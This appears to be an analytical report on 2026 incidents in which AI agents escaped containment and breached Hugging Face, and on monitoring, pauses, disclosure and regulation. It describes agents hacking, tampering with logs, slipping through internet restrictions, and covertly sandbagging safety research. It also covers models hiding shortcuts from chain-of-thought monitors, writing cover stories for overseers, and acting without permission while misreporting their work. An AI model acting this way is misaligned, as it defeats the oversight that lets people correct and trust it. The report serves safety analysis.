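Flagging most dangerous actions may be enough to raise an alarm. If a reviewer misses one dangerous action in ten and an attack takes ten of them, all ten would go unflagged in only one of every ten billion attacks, if the misses were independent. The misses probably aren't independent, because a reviewer that misjudges one kind of action is likely to misjudge it every time. In July, an agent that found a working method could also post it on a message board for hundreds of other agents.

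OpenAI also says that the wider monitoring of actions and reasoning it introduced after the attack would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This second claim is weaker evidence, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what such an attack looks like. An alert also achieves nothing if people decide to carry on, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June.

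*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's rule for its most serious alerts. If staff cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The alarm on 27 June was genuine, so under this rule staff should have paused the run.

A rule that work must stop at every alarm is hard to follow if most alarms are false. Suppose that one session in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor flags 90 percent of the dangerous sessions and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. In ten million sessions it would flag 90 dangerous sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. People would soon look for reasons to ignore the alarms.

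A second, more careful check can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 95 percent of the real alarms and only 1 percent of the false ones, about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. Nearly half of the remaining alarms are real, but the two checks together miss about 14 dangerous sessions, compared with ten for the first check alone. OpenAI's new system also works in stages. A simple detector runs all the time, and detectors that need more computing power examine what it flags. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

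### Behaviour that leaves few traces

Ordinary security tools raised the alarms on 27 June, 19 July and 28 July. They did not need to read an agent's reasoning, because breaking into computers tends to produce unusual traffic or logins. Poor work tends not to produce such signs, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect when GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research.

A monitor that reads the chain of thought might catch such behaviour if the model writes down what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, which would have looked like success to anyone reading the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without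 mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

A monitor that read only the reasoning would thus have gone from missing about one shortcut in nine to missing more than one in three. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A less careful developer might penalise it on purpose, since punishing a model for writing about cheating looks like an obvious way to reduce cheating.

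thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, examines Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and concludes that the finished model's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but this makes it worse at hard tasks. That is some comfort, because a serious attack would be a hard task, though a more capable model might not pay the same price.

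OpenAI also relies heavily on written reasoning. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to lie in their chain of thought, according to Fortune (2026). The accident at Google shows that a training mistake can easily undermine such a design.

Agents may also alter the records that people use to check on them. OpenAI says none of the tampering it found in the July attack affected the logs its monitors see. Cotra writes in *the hugging face attack surprised me* that agents did affect parts of the logs she and the other investigators were reading. Both statements could be true if the investigators had a different version of the records. Outside investigators usually have to use whatever version a company gives them.

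### Decisions to stop

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all work with the research model behind most of the attack. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The reasons it gave were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring.

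Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, by contrast, saw no need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their tests after the summer's incidents.

The slowdown led to a restricted release of Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI first judged that the model might have critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company had by then confirmed this ability and planned to limit the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers at first.

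Later that month OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", meaning it gave up less easily, and described a trade-off between that and staying within scope.

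Of these decisions, the cancellation is the clearest example of a company acting on a warning from its own tests. Nobody can know how much harm it prevented. Such decisions are expensive because customers want an agent that keeps working when it meets an obstacle.

The summer's pause did not end the escapes. About a week before the cancellation, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models because an agent had found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, this pause covered tasks involving external tools.

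Many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release, according to Mint, so holding back a release would not have prevented them. Companies also use unreleased models for real work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had no plans to release but used heavily for coding, agent tasks and producing data.

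### Doubts inside the companies

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Her Axios report relies on more than two dozen sources who know about the internal debates. They said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

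The sources also told Mills that the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, they went further than the model in Google's accident, which left things out. A false explanation is worse for a monitor than a missing one, because a missing one gives the monitor a reason to look more closely.

Outsiders cannot check these accounts, and Mills does not say what share of employees agree. At least one researcher, Marks, expressed similar concerns openly. According to Fortune (2026), he said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

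Khlaaf's suspicion that frightening stories make a company's products look powerful is less convincing here, because some of these employees accuse their own executives of losing touch with the risks. Still, their fears are better evidence that the companies lack a reliable way to control their systems than evidence of how likely a disaster is.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The July attack supports this. A company that keeps its strongest models for its own use exposes fewer outsiders to them, but also limits how many can test them.

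### What companies tell others

Disclosure can prevent harm elsewhere. Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might not have searched its own records and found the intrusions it had missed.

The details came more slowly. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding more information and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report came out in August. That was still faster than the median of 70 days that Manifold Security found between an agent's first harmful action and disclosure.

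Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti suggested to IT Brew that people reporting agent incidents could learn from the public catalogue of software flaws, which gives each flaw a number and a description. An agent incident is harder to describe, because it may depend on the model, its instructions and its surroundings. Manifold found that companies had not fully revealed 92 percent of the core details about the agents' set-up.

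METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which the Hugging Face investigators could not do with the main model. Shutting down a dangerous model quickly may be right, but it can also prevent people from finding out why it was dangerous.

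### What the law requires

State laws in New York and California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and Illinois (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026) now require some of this. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

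| Rules | Status | What they require of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
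| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Strengthen internal controls, monitoring and detection |

Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* links the Accord to warnings about losing control of AI and to the escape of OpenAI's models. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

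These rules would probably not have helped OpenAI notice much sooner what its agents were doing. A company can report only what it has discovered, so the eight days before OpenAI noticed would not have broken any of these deadlines. It told the public two days after the alert of 19 July, which is soon enough to meet even New York's deadline. In Anthropic's January case, a deadline would not have helped for seven months.

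The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow in places. California's SB 53, as enacted, covers loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, but the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get past the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could dispute whether the July attack meets those conditions.

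SB 53 partly addresses unreleased models by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Its whistleblower protections could also help employees like those who spoke to Mills, who would otherwise depend on a reporter to keep their names secret.

Companies write their own safety frameworks, though. ZURB reports that an organisation called Guidelight AI Standards graded five AI companies on their published plans for containing an escaped model. OpenAI did best, with 3 out of 5, and Meta showed no evidence of having a plan. A lawyer explained that if a company makes a very specific promise and breaks it, regulators may treat the promise as deceptive marketing. So if a law only requires companies to publish plans, they may publish vague ones.

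Audits could do more, because an auditor can ask whether a company's monitors cover its tests and what staff did about earlier alarms. An auditor who asked the right questions in early July might have found the gaps at OpenAI. But an annual audit could easily miss a problem that developed between May and July, and Illinois's audits do not start until 2028.

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding regulation in June and said transparency alone was no longer enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that companies will not get out of this trap unless someone enforces common rules uniformly. Such rules would also reduce the competitive pressure Marks described, because a company that stopped to fix a problem would have less reason to fear that its rivals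 would carry on.

### Whether small failures are enough to learn from

OpenAI has made the most detailed case for learning from failures as they happen, using the example of the model that got past restrictions to post its results on GitHub. After adding safeguards, the company recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was minor. In the several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI saw no serious attempt by the model to get round the safeguards.

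OpenAI published this account on 20 July, one day after the alert that exposed the Hugging Face agents. It had learned the right lesson about persistent models but had not applied it to the hacking tests.

In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus complains that developers deal with such problems through "afterthought, rather than forethought". Fixing problems after they occur has made many technologies safer, including aircraft, but it works only if people survive the early failures and learn from them in time.

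Suppose that the same fault causes *s* small failures a year and, on average, *d* disastrous ones. People notice a share *q* of the small failures, and a share *a* of those they notice leads them to remove the fault. If failures happen at random, the chance that people remove the fault before the first disaster is

(*s* × *q* × *a*) / (*s* × *q* × *a* + *d*)

The table assumes 100 small failures for each disastrous one.

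| Small failures that people notice | Noticed failures that lead to a fix | Chance that the fix comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 96% |
| 10% | 50% | 83% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |

These shares are invented, but the events of 2026 give some idea of what changes them. On three occasions before the attack, OpenAI's staff saw part of what the agents were doing but did not fix the underlying problem, so *a* was low. It rose sharply after July, when the company paused training and expanded its monitoring. The improvement from eight days to 18 minutes suggests *q* rose too, at least for agents that reach the internet.

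Cotra worries that *q* will fall again. The July agents were fairly easy to investigate afterwards because they had barely considered people. She writes that future groups of agents could hide their actions better and that companies could conceal the problems, so she is not sure people will get another warning this clear. She told Axios that concentrating only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look just as hard for gaps if their motives have not changed.

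Defences can improve as well. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so more capable agents would also face more capable monitors. Whether that keeps *q* high depends partly on whether the monitors share the agents' faults.

The formula also assumes that a disaster has smaller versions. Agents that delete files give people plenty of chances to learn, because they delete small things far more often than important ones. An attempt to take control of an AI company might have few smaller versions that anyone would recognise, in which case *s* is close to zero and better monitoring of small failures hardly helps. To prevent a failure like that, a company has to rely on limits it sets beforehand, such as not giving agents control of anything the company could not take back. It would have to set those limits without an incident to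 justify them, and OpenAI was unwilling to stop its tests in June despite an alarm.
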